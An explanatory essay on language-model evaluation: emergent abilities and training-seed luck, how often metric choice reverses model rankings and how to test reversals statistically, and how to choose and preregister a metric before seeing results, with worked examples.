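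A 9-million-parameter model learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, but it did not isolate the digits that needed a carry, which made up at most 51% of any group. After the split by direction, they made up 97% of one group. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of tokens with a shared grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

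In the addition model, 36% of the groups had their sharpest change after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none when the researchers used the ordinary loss. The formula finds the sharpest change in each curve even if that change is gradual, so the 36% can include groups with no large jump. The graphs of individual groups are better evidence of jumps, and some show sudden drops that are much harder to see in the ordinary loss.

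*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) had already found something similar in BERT, an older language model. In one version of its training, the model's handling of phrases changed abruptly while its overall loss on new text fell smoothly.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. At a distinct point early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words. Word length, vocabulary and the number of correct words showed this change, but the loss curve did not. The study covers only one small model. Counting correct words is also a harsh metric, since one wrong letter spoils a word, so steady progress on letters could account for some of the apparent suddenness.

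### The luck of the training run

Two training runs with the same model size and data can produce different results if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and usually the order in which it reads the data. Graphs of performance against scale usually show only one run at each size, so a jump between two sizes might be partly luck.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did poorly, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

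For example, suppose that training runs at five model sizes succeed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. Averaged over many runs, the success rate rises by 20 percentage points at each step. If a developer trains only one model of each size, the most likely outcome is that the two smallest fail and the two largest succeed, which looks like an ability appearing suddenly.

Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous counterpart to exact match, which requires every token to be right. The runs still fell into two groups, so the split did not depend on exact match.

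They found the same kind of split on MMLU. Training large models 80 times would be very expensive, so they took two small Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the final layers' parameters with random values and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Each version of the experiment used 80 seeds.

| Model | MMLU share of training data | Result on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
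| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All runs around 25% or above |

A score near 0% is worse than guessing and means the model failed to answer in the required format. Much of this split is therefore between models that learned to name an option and models that didn't. Learning to do that is less impressive than learning law or physics. But the loss on the test questions also split into groups, while the loss on ordinary training text did not.

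These results don't rule out real thresholds. In the addition experiment, highly successful runs appeared quite suddenly when the models reached three layers, but the most common result improved only at a larger size. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably have placed the threshold too high. Nobody has published 200 runs of a model the size of GPT-3, so it is unknown how much of its jump in arithmetic was luck.

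### How often do forecasts from small models work?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published results on 46 tasks to see how often a simple formula could predict scores from the loss. The formula was

score = a × e^(cx) + b,

where x is the loss on a sample of text and a, b and c are constants. It fitted 18 tasks well, or 39%. On the others, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or rose suddenly. The 39% is therefore not a measure of how rare sudden jumps are, since many of the failures were of other kinds.

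The choice of text used to measure the loss could also reverse a comparison. Some of the models had trained on C4 and others on RedPajama, two large collections of text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when the researchers measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. The models' CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons but were plotted against a different measurement of loss.

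Small differences in set-up mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that shared ten tasks. On a common-sense test, one project's scores followed the formula closely and the other's rose and fell, perhaps partly because the projects offered different numbers of answer options. On another test, one project found no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

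Forecasts are more reliable under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute, but adds that these trends frequently break down in realistic settings, where developers use different methods and post-training can bring out latent abilities. Models with similar compute can then differ widely.

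Another approach is to make the jump happen earlier. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work by Snell and others, who gave small models extra training on a task so that the ability appeared at a smaller size. They then used this shift to fit a forecast. This method needs no smooth substitute for accuracy, but the forecaster must already know which task to train on.

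### Sharp, surprising, or new inside?

Unpredictability doesn't follow from Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability, although they treated it as a consequence. The successful forecast with PassUntil suggests that such an ability can be predicted. People now use "emergence" for the shape of a curve, the failure to predict it and a change in how the model works, and the evidence is different for each.

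Performance can still rise sharply when the metric is continuous. The best-supported case is MMLU, where two research groups using different models and different continuous scores found a flat stretch followed by a clear rise. Neither result shows a literal break, and the rise may partly reflect learning the format of the test. For GPT-3's arithmetic, the metric remains a good explanation for much of the jump.

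The original jumps in performance surprised the people who found them, and rescoring the results later doesn't change that. Whether developers can predict the next jump depends on the task. The overall loss is much easier to forecast than the score on a particular test, and a continuous metric only partly reduces that difference. When some training runs produce an ability and others don't, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that the next model will have it.

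A curve of test scores, whether smooth or sharp, can't show whether the underlying mechanism changed. The addition experiments are good evidence that small models can learn particular skills abruptly while their average loss falls smoothly. It is plausible that large models do the same, but these experiments don't establish that such changes caused the jumps on well-known benchmarks.

Some philosophers would call the abilities emergent whatever the metric. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds are beside the point, because an ability such as recognising a cat belongs to the whole network and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of single artificial neurons. In that sense, an ability could be emergent even if it improved gradually and developers had predicted it exactly.

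## How often do rankings really change, and when is a change only noise?

When researchers score the same outputs with two similar metrics, typically between 2% and 15% of model pairs reverse order. Many of those pairs were nearly tied, so some of the reversals are only noise.

### How closely do metrics agree?

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.70 means that 15% of the pairs are in opposite order.

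Afolabi and Lee (2026), in *RankShift*, tested 16 models that convert images of document pages into text. They scored the text by edit distance, which counts the characters that need changing, and by BLEU and METEOR, which measure word overlap. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, tested ten models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question. They ranked these models by accuracy and by the Brier score, both adjusted for what a model could get by guessing.

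| Metrics compared | Models | Kendall's tau | Pairs that change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and Brier score | 10 | 0.96 | 1 of 45 |
| BLEU and METEOR | 16 | 0.87 | 8 of 120 |
| Edit distance and METEOR | 16 | 0.77 | 14 of 120 |
| Edit distance and BLEU | 16 | 0.70 | 18 of 120 |

Accuracy and the Brier score probably agree so well here partly because the models differ a lot in quality. Their adjusted Brier scores range from 0.40 to 0.71, so few pairs are close enough to swap ranks. Another likely reason is that each model gives a probability to every option, so right answers improve its Brier score.

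Among the document models, dots.ocr led by edit distance, but Youtu-Parsing, which was fourth by that metric, led by both BLEU and METEOR. Even so, the metric mattered least of the three things that Afolabi and Lee varied. Rankings on different types of page had an average tau of only 0.48, and the rankings on academic papers and on research reports were almost unrelated (0.07).

The way the benchmark matches text mattered even more. It normally cuts each page into segments and pairs them with segments of the correct text, which it stores in two formats. With this matching, switching between the formats gave an average tau of 0.33 and reversed about 32% of model pairs. In the most extreme comparison, GLMOCR fell from second place to 13th and RolmOCR rose from 14th to fifth. Matching is part of turning stored outputs into a score, so a change in matching is also a change of metric in the broad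 sense. The rankings from BLEU, METEOR and edit distance could differ less because all three metrics compared the same pairs of segments.

A reversal rate of 32% is high, but two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs. In *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, Kendiukhov (2026) found the same 32% rate when he changed the reference database used to score methods for working out which genes control which. Changing how the evaluation matched gene names reversed none of 165 pairs, although it greatly increased the number of predictions that could be scored.

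The choice of questions can also matter more than the choice of metric. Šuppa and Kopčan compared the ranking on their main set of tests with the rankings on their other sets and found a tau between 0.33 and 0.64. GPT-6 Luna came eighth of ten on the main set and first on a collection of exam questions.

How well two metrics agree can depend on a setting that isn't part of either metric's name, such as the number of genes they cover. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) ranked models that predict how a change to a cell affects its genes. Two metrics that check whether a model finds the right genes agreed well when they covered 50 genes (tau of 0.83) but hardly at all when they covered 4,000 (tau of 0.03). Over the same range, the agreement between squared error and correlation fell only from 0.77 to 0.66.

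Some rankings change even when the metric stays the same. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) replayed 141 updates to a leaderboard for forecasting models, ordering the models by their average rank across datasets. Adding new models reversed the order of 20 pairs in the top ten, although neither model in any pair had changed. This can't happen when the leaderboard uses the geometric mean of each model's errors, because that score doesn't depend on the other models.

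A perfect tau can be misleading if there are only a few models. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowd workers with experts as judges of six models, and both groups ranked the models in the same order. But when the researchers resampled the questions, at least one model changed place 28% of the time. Adjacent models in the ranking were about 4 points apart on average. If ten models had covered the same range, the average gap would have been about 2.2 points, and the chance of at least one model changing place would have been 86%.

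### When one swap matters

Kendall's tau gives every pair of models the same weight. In a ranking of ten models, swapping first and second place gives a tau of 0.96, and so does swapping ninth and tenth. Only the first swap matters to someone who will use only the best model.

In *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied six methods for choosing an image-recognition model for a new task without testing any models on it. Each method ranked 43 models for each of 22 tasks. Researchers usually judge such methods by how many of the true top five they find, or by Kendall's tau among the top five. Kwon and colleagues instead measured regret, the accuracy lost by using a method's first choice rather than the best model.

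They then compared the methods two at a time on each task. The method that found more of the top five had the worse first choice in 25.7% of comparisons. The method with the higher tau had the worse first choice in 43.1%, not much better than a coin toss. In these cases, following the ranking metric lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points for the top-five measure and 2.5 points for tau.

These disagreements are about methods for choosing models, so they don't show how often two models change places. The researchers also designed two of the six methods themselves to minimise regret, while some of the older ones were tuned to do well on the ranking metrics. That may have increased the disagreement.

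### How to test a reversal

We can check whether a reversal is more than noise by comparing the two models item by item. We subtract model B's score from model A's on each item, then average the differences over the test to get A's lead under one metric. We then calculate A's lead under the other metric in the same way.

A bootstrap shows how much each lead depends on the particular items in the test. If the test has 400 items, draw 400 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate both leads. The same draw must be used for both models and both metrics. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results for each metric forms a 95% interval. For a large test, this is close to

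average difference ± 1.96 × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of items.

A reversal is established only if the two intervals lie on opposite sides of zero. Suppose two models each give 400 answers, and each answer has four parts.

| Answers | A's correct parts | B's correct parts | A − B, exact match | A − B, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
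| 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 295 | Same as B | Same as A | 0 | 0 |

Model A leads by 7.5 points on exact match, with an interval from 2.9 to 12.1. On partial credit it trails by 0.9 points, and the interval for its lead runs from −2.8 to 0.9. The winner has changed, but the second interval includes zero, so A may be slightly better on partial credit too.

Testing whether the lead changes between metrics is not enough to establish a reversal. Here A's lead over B is 8.4 points higher on exact match than on partial credit, with an interval from 4.8 to 12.1, which is clearly more than zero. That would also be true if A won by 10 points on exact match and by 2 on partial credit, and then A would rank first on both.

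If A fails completely on 40 answers instead of 15, and the models tie on only 270, the exact-match result stays the same. But on partial credit, A now trails by 5.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to −3.1. The two metrics' intervals lie on opposite sides of zero, which establishes the reversal.

Comparing the models on the same items makes the test more sensitive. If A got 60% of its answers fully right and B got 52.5%, treating the scores as results from two separate tests would give the gap between them a margin of error of 6.9 points instead of 4.6. This is why separate intervals for each model, like those published for Prophet Arena, can overlap even when one model is clearly better.

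Resampling should follow the structure of the test. If ten questions are about the same document, resampling documents is better than resampling questions, because a model that misreads the document may get all ten wrong. When another AI model judges the answers, its verdicts may also vary between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) accounts for this by resampling the prompts for both models together and then picking one of several judging runs at random for each prompt.

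Anyone who tests many pairs will also find some reversals by chance. Suppose A is clearly ahead of B on one metric and exactly level with it on the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on the second metric has a 2.5% chance of falling entirely on B's side of zero. If all 120 pairs on a leaderboard of 16 models were like this, we should expect about three false reversals.

### Thirteen reversals in 57 checks

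*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) reports a large audit of ranking reversals, mostly among models that read a document and list the relations it describes, such as which person was born in which city. The researchers stored the models' predictions, changed one scoring choice at a time and checked whether the order of two models reversed. They mainly compared models by the gap between their scores on relations within one sentence and on relations that span several, so most of the checks don't concern which model is better overall.

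Across 57 checks on 21 pairs of models, the ranking reversed 13 times. Ten reversals came from changing the threshold above which a model's score for a possible relation counts as a prediction. Three came from a revised answer key, and none from changing the scoring function.

All ten threshold reversals come from switching between a rule that sets every model's threshold at 0.5 and one that lets each model use its own. Some of these models learn their threshold during training, and forcing them to use 0.5 lowers their F1, which here measures overlap with the relations in the answer key, by 47 to 61 points. The fixed threshold seems a poor choice for such models, but published results don't all use the same rule. Of ten papers that Lu and colleagues could classify, seven used learned or adaptive thresholds, one used a fixed threshold and two didn't say.

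Their main example comes from the revised answer key, which adds relations the original annotators missed. The example compares two models, versions of ATLOP and P3M, by the gap described above.

| | Difference between the models' gaps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer key | 0.0309 | 0.0167 to 0.0455 |
| Revised answer key | −0.0053 | −0.0190 to 0.0086 |
| Change | 0.0363 | 0.0204 to 0.0529 |

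The change is clearly real, but the researchers acknowledge that the result under the revised key is a statistical tie. The same was true in the first version of the numerical example. Across the whole audit, the change remained significant after a correction for multiple tests in 34 of the 57 checks, but in 24 of those 34 the order of the models stayed the same.

The audit also re-scored three published comparisons by F1. One kept its order. Another had already failed to reproduce under the original key, so the revised key couldn't be the cause. In the third, a model called DREEAM had a published lead of 0.33 points over ATLOP. In the audit, DREEAM led by 0.6 points under the original key, which counted as a tie, and was clearly behind under the revised key, by about 2.2 points. The change met the test for a reversal only when the researchers retrained ATLOP in a different way, which put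 the intervals for the difference under the two keys on opposite sides of zero in all three repetitions.

That result doesn't make ATLOP the better design, because both models had learned from training data with many relations missing. When Lu and colleagues trained them on the revised data instead, DREEAM was ahead again by 0.48 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.88.

These results also come from retrained copies of the two published models, which the audit used because the released versions scored well below their published results when the researchers ran them with the original code. Removing up to 2% of the copies' correct predictions didn't change any of the verdicts on the published comparisons, but the original models might still behave differently. Scores can also vary more between training runs than resampling the test documents suggests. In one comparison on a Chinese dataset,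 the standard deviation between runs was about five times the half-width of the interval from resampling documents.

Lu and colleagues registered some of their analyses in advance, but the 57 checks were exploratory. Some of the registered predictions failed. The researchers expected one result to have the same sign in fewer than 80% of 15 runs, but it did in 13 (87%). They also predicted a correlation of at least 0.7 between how much scores move and how much rankings change, but found −0.96. That figure comes from only six data points on two very different tasks, and they consider the test uninformative.

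In other fields, changing the scoring function reversed some comparisons between translation systems, but none between search systems or among three programming models. Among 16 systems that translate German into English, switching from BLEU to chrF, which compares short strings of characters, reversed 3 of 120 pairs. Switching to BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, reversed 10.

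Most of the reversals outside document reading were between models with very close scores. On TACRED, another relation extraction test, a corrected answer key reversed 88 of 990 model pairs. All 88 were statistical ties, and 40 were within half a point. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) added search systems to a comparison in 500 random orders. On two datasets, no pair reversed. On another, more than half of the orders produced a reversal, but nearly always in a pair whose final scores differed by 0.000014.

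### What does it cost to declare a tie?

If metrics disagree about two models, one option is to call the models tied. Lu and colleagues put the metrics' scores on a common scale, average them for each model and calculate an interval for the difference between the two averages. If the interval includes zero, they count the models as tied.

They tried the rule on systems that translate German and Chinese into English, using BLEU, chrF and BERTScore.

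| | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems | 120 | 105 |
| Pairs that reverse between metrics | 11 | 3 |
| Reversing pairs that the rule calls tied | 11 | 3 |
| All ties | 56 | 25 |
| False ties | 37 | 22 |

The rule caught every reversal, but it also classed nearly half of the German pairs as ties. A tie counts as false here if at least one metric, used alone, showed a clear difference. Such a tie may still be correct, since that metric may be wrong or another may favour the other system. Using a single metric and its interval also produced false ties, at rates of 59% to 71% for German and 86% to 91% for Chinese, and no single metric caught all 14 reversals.

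The rule did less well elsewhere. On translation tests from another year, it caught 73% of 180 reversals, compared with 69% for the best single metric. On the document models, it caught only 3 of 13. Changing the threshold can turn a large lead for one model into a large lead for the other, and the average of the two may not be near zero. Lu and colleagues suggest using the rule only where few pairs reverse, and otherwise deciding which scoring choice is right.

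A tie between two translation systems can still be useful to a company, which could reasonably buy the cheaper one. A researcher testing whether a small improvement works would learn much less from a tie, and would need a larger test or a less noisy metric.

### Why pass-or-fail scores carry less signal

Suppose two small models attempt 500 difficult problems, and one solves 10 while the other solves 15. Their scores are 2% and 3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Both models fail nearly all the problems, and the ones they both fail don't help us compare their scores. But each model gives some probability to the correct answer on every problem, so a continuous metric can use all 500.

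*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compares how much scores differ between models with how much one model's scores vary near the end of training. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. If models score between 40% and 50%, with an average of 45%, and a typical model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across those checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 10.

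Developers care about this because they often train small models on different datasets to decide which data to use for a large one. Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters, each trained on one of 25 datasets, to predict which of two datasets would produce the better model with 1 billion parameters. They compared each benchmark's usual metric, such as accuracy, with bits per byte, which is based on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

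| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Better dataset picked, usual metric | Better dataset picked, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
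| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The gain is largest in mathematics and programming, where small models rarely produce a fully correct answer. On MMLU, the usual metric already worked well. On PIQA, the continuous metric had more signal but picked the right dataset slightly less often.

Heineman and colleagues test how well each metric predicts the large models' order on that same metric. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that bits per byte ranks small and large models in much the same way. It doesn't show that the chosen model will solve more problems. Even a metric unrelated to problem solving, such as how often a model uses the letter "e", might give very stable rankings.

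*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by always comparing the large models on accuracy. It used the same 25 datasets and ten multiple-choice tests. Ranking the datasets by how well models with 150 million parameters performed picked the better dataset in about 80% of comparisons. On five of the ten tests, the probability that small models gave to the correct answer predicted the large models' accuracy better than the small models' accuracy did, at least when the small models were very small. Metrics that penalised a model for giving probability to the wrong options didn't have this advantage, which fits the earlier evidence that competition from wrong options makes scores harder to predict.

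Researchers can also reduce noise without changing the metric. When Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 million parameters to predict the ranking of larger ones, averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the most signal relative to noise also gave better predictions than using the whole test.

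The advantage of continuous metrics shrinks as models improve. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored 26 models of 2 billion parameters each during training and compared metrics by whether their scores rose steadily, stayed well above chance and kept the models in a stable order. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous metric, beat other metrics in 93% of its comparisons, while accuracy did so in 6%. For three larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. Three models are too few to show where the advantage ends, but accuracy becomes more informative once models can do the tasks.

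Qian and colleagues also scored six Norwegian models, each trained on different data, in two ways that differed in the metric, the question format and three other respects. The two rankings had a tau of −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed places. The dataset that came first under one set-up came last under the other. By the researchers' own criteria, the better metric for models of this size comes from one set-up and the better question format from the other, so those criteria can't be used to settle which dataset is best.

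## How should a metric be chosen and fixed before the results are seen?

Statistical tests can show that a reversal is real, but which metric to trust depends on what the comparison is for. Anyone choosing between models should therefore derive the metric from the decision they need to make and write the metric down before seeing any scores.

### From a decision to a metric

It usually helps to ask how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, whether half-finished work has any value, and whether someone will check the output before using it.

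Suppose an insurer wants a model to answer customers' questions about what their policies cover. Employees do this now, at a cost of $5 per question. A correct answer from the model saves that $5, and a question that the model passes to an employee saves nothing. A wrong answer loses the insurer $20 on average in complaints and refunds, four times what a right one saves, so the metric is

share correct − 4 × share wrong.

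Customers see the model's first answer, so the model gets one attempt. A customer who acts on an answer that leaves out a condition, such as a deadline for claims, may lose money, so an incomplete answer counts as wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 78% |
| Wrong | 10% | 4% |
| Passed to an employee | 5% | 18% |
| Score if customers see the answer directly (penalty 4) | 0.45 | 0.62 |
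| Score if an employee checks it first (penalty 0.25) | 0.83 | 0.77 |

B is the better model for this job, although A answers more questions correctly. B's lead of 0.17 is worth about 85 cents per question.

The last row covers the case where employees check every draft before sending it and catch every mistake. If a correct draft saves $4 and a wrong one wastes $1 of their time, the penalty is only 0.25, and A is the better model.

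The insurer can only estimate these costs, but a rough estimate is enough here. The two models tie at a penalty of about 1.2, so B is better for unchecked answers whether a mistake costs $10 or $50.

If users need probabilities, the metric should reflect the thresholds at which they act. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology sends emergency services a storm outlook with three categories, divided at chances of about 10% and 30%. Loveday and colleagues evaluate it with a score based on points on the Murphy diagram, which shows a forecast's average penalty at each threshold.

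### A procedure from medical imaging

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of reasoning into a formal procedure for biomedical imaging. A consortium of 73 experts developed the procedure through five workshops and nine surveys. It covers programs that classify images or find and outline things in them, such as tumours or cells.

The user first describes the problem in a "fingerprint", a list of properties such as how large the structures are, whether their exact boundaries matter and how reliable the reference annotations are. The user then follows a decision tree from the fingerprint to suitable metrics. The last step is to apply them correctly, for example by scoring each image before averaging over images, because pixels in the same image are not independent.

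A program that outlines a tumour for radiotherapy has to get the edges right. The centres may matter much more than the edges when a program outlines cells so that researchers can track their movement. The same kind of neural network could do both jobs, but the two uses need different metrics.

The choice of metric also depends on the size of the structures. A common metric, the Dice score, is twice the overlap between the program's outline and the reference, divided by their combined size. A program that misses one pixel of a 400-pixel tumour scores 0.999, but one that misses one pixel of a four-pixel tumour scores 0.86. If the reference could be off by a pixel, the lower score may not reflect a mistake by the program. The framework therefore advises against overlap metrics when the structures are consistently small and the reference may be unreliable.

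When some mistakes are worse than others, the framework generally recommends expected cost, which gives each kind of mistake its own weight, much like the insurer's score. It also warns that resemblance to the formula used in training the model is not a good reason to choose a metric.

The evidence for the framework is expert agreement. Each part needed the support of more than 75% of the experts, and at most 7% disagreed with any part of the main decision tree. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another. They also recommend using several complementary metrics, so a user who can adopt only one program still has to decide which metric to prioritize.

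### Why the choice must come first

After seeing the scores, people can often find a plausible reason to prefer the metric that favours their own model. If two models are equally good and three metrics vary independently, each model has an 87.5% chance of leading on at least one metric. Metrics that score the same answers are usually correlated, which lowers that chance, but it stays above 50% unless the metrics always agree.

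Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from research on reposting on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, while a model that uses the same data to predict the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. Few posts get ten reposts, so a program that always answered "no" would also be right nearly every time. A researcher who tried both versions could publish the first as a success without mentioning the second.

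Medicine has long dealt with this problem. A clinical trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, pain and days in hospital, and many countries require researchers to register their outcomes in advance. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether published articles kept to the outcomes planned in advance. They compared the articles for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with each trial's original protocol or registry entry.

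Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The articles correctly reported 74 of the 97 primary outcomes (76%) that the researchers had specified in advance. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without labelling them as new. Goldacre and colleagues didn't object to changes that were disclosed in the article.

The 87% figure includes trials whose only fault was in a secondary outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome. A discrepancy doesn't prove that the researchers were hiding a bad result, but there is evidence that results influence these changes. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 primary outcome changes that could be assessed favoured statistically significant results.

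Registration helps only if someone compares the plan with the published article. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five rejected all of theirs.

A plan can also be too vague to prevent a later choice of metric. Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, reanalysed a trial of two blood transfusion policies for patients with internal bleeding. They defined the trial's main clinical outcome, "further bleeding", in eight ways, varying whether bleeding that had never stopped counted, whether a doctor had to see the blood directly, and whether the count ended when the patient left hospital or after 28 days.

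Under all eight definitions of further bleeding, its odds were lower with the more restrictive policy, so the order never reversed, but the difference was significant under only five. Under one definition, the odds were 0.94 times those with the other policy, which could easily be chance. Under another, they were 0.23 times as high, and the difference was highly significant. Kahan and Jairath suggest registering the computer code that will calculate the outcome.

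### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistering a study means filing a dated plan before running it. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the main archive of research on language processing and found only four papers that mentioned the practice. They proposed a list of questions for researchers to answer in advance, including how they will measure output quality and which data they will use. They also argued for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result.

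Hofman and colleagues designed a two-stage form. Before training a model, researchers name the metric, any threshold it needs and the models they will compare against. Before testing it, they describe the finished model and record any changes to the plan. The sample answer for the metric lists several options joined by "or". Researchers writing a real plan would have to pick one, or state which takes priority if the metrics rank the models differently.

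Six doctoral students, who each built a model that predicts depression in teenagers, tried the form in 90-minute sessions. Some named a metric but forgot to say how they would average it over classes, and one of them later added this in the space for changes. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three of the six described steps that would reuse the test data, which the form is meant to prevent. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the form made anyone's results more reliable.

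In machine learning, the data are often public before a study begins. Researchers can therefore explore the data first and register only the hypotheses that worked, as Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) point out in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. One solution is to collect new test data, which would also discourage researchers from tuning their methods to old benchmarks.

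*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes another approach for studies that use a language model to label data. Researchers register their prompts, settings and scoring rules, then run the study on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned their settings to that model. In the period the paper covers, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

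To test this, they gave 20 models two tasks on which any effect had to be false. One was to spot AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The other was to compare 100 pairs of days and say on which day of each pair a person had eaten fewer calories, when nobody had tried to change the person's diet between the two days. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each model and counted a result as a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

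The false effect disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. The researchers also registered the experiment itself, and six of seven false effects disappeared on the first model released after that.

The diet result is weaker evidence than it seems. About 31% of the time, a model that chose at random would pick the later day at least 53 times out of 100. Many of the 44 false effects may therefore have been luck, and a lucky result would disappear about 69% of the time anyway. The experiment also doesn't show how registration changes what researchers do.

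A buyer comparing two existing models can't wait for the next one, but new questions can serve the same purpose.

### How XDecideBench changed its primary metric

The history of XDecideBench, Šuppa and Kopčan's benchmark from the previous section, shows what a dated record can and can't establish. The benchmark has a main test suite, Core12, and eight other suites.

| Time in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
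|---|---|
| 4th, 00:56 | The researchers fix a protocol with accuracy as the primary metric |
| 7th, 14:44 | Core12 runs begin |
| 8th, 17:10 | Brier skill becomes the primary metric for all suites |
| 8th, 19:18 | Runs on the other eight suites begin |
| 9th, 12:00 | The researchers register two hypotheses about a new set of questions, before running any model on it |

Brier skill is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by that of a simple reference forecast, such as equal probabilities for every answer. Šuppa and Kopčan give two reasons for using it that don't depend on which model wins. It rewards honest probabilities and, unlike the log score, stays finite when a company rounds a small probability down to zero.

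Most of the Core12 runs had finished before the change of metric, so the researchers could have known which models it would help. This hardly mattered, because the two metrics rank the models on Core12 in almost the same order. For the other eight suites, the researchers chose the metric before any model had answered a question.

That mattered more on one of those suites, which asks models to rate how toxic a text is on an ordered scale. A score that gives credit for near misses would reverse the order of about eight of the 45 pairs of models and move GPT-6 Luna from fifth place to second. Such a score may well suit an ordered scale better, but the researchers can't be accused of choosing Brier skill for the ranking it produced.

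### A specimen protocol

The insurer could compare its two models under the following plan.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose a model to answer customers' policy questions without a human check |
| Questions | Draw 2,000 at random from those that arrive after the prompt is final, and give all of them to both models |
| Primary metric | Share correct − 4 × share wrong |
| Answer extraction | Score the text that the insurer's software would show the customer. If the software can't read the output, count an abstention, because the customer would go to an employee |
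| Cut-off | An answer is correct only if it is right about the cover and includes every condition on a checklist. Otherwise it is wrong |
| Marking | Two employees mark each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settles disagreements |
| Abstentions | 0 points. An answer that ends with "please confirm with our staff" is still an answer |
| Attempts | One per question, with the settings that customers will get. After a server error, try once more, then count an abstention |
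| Averaging | Give every question equal weight, and resample by customer to get a 95% interval |
| Smallest difference that counts | 0.10, or 50 cents per question |
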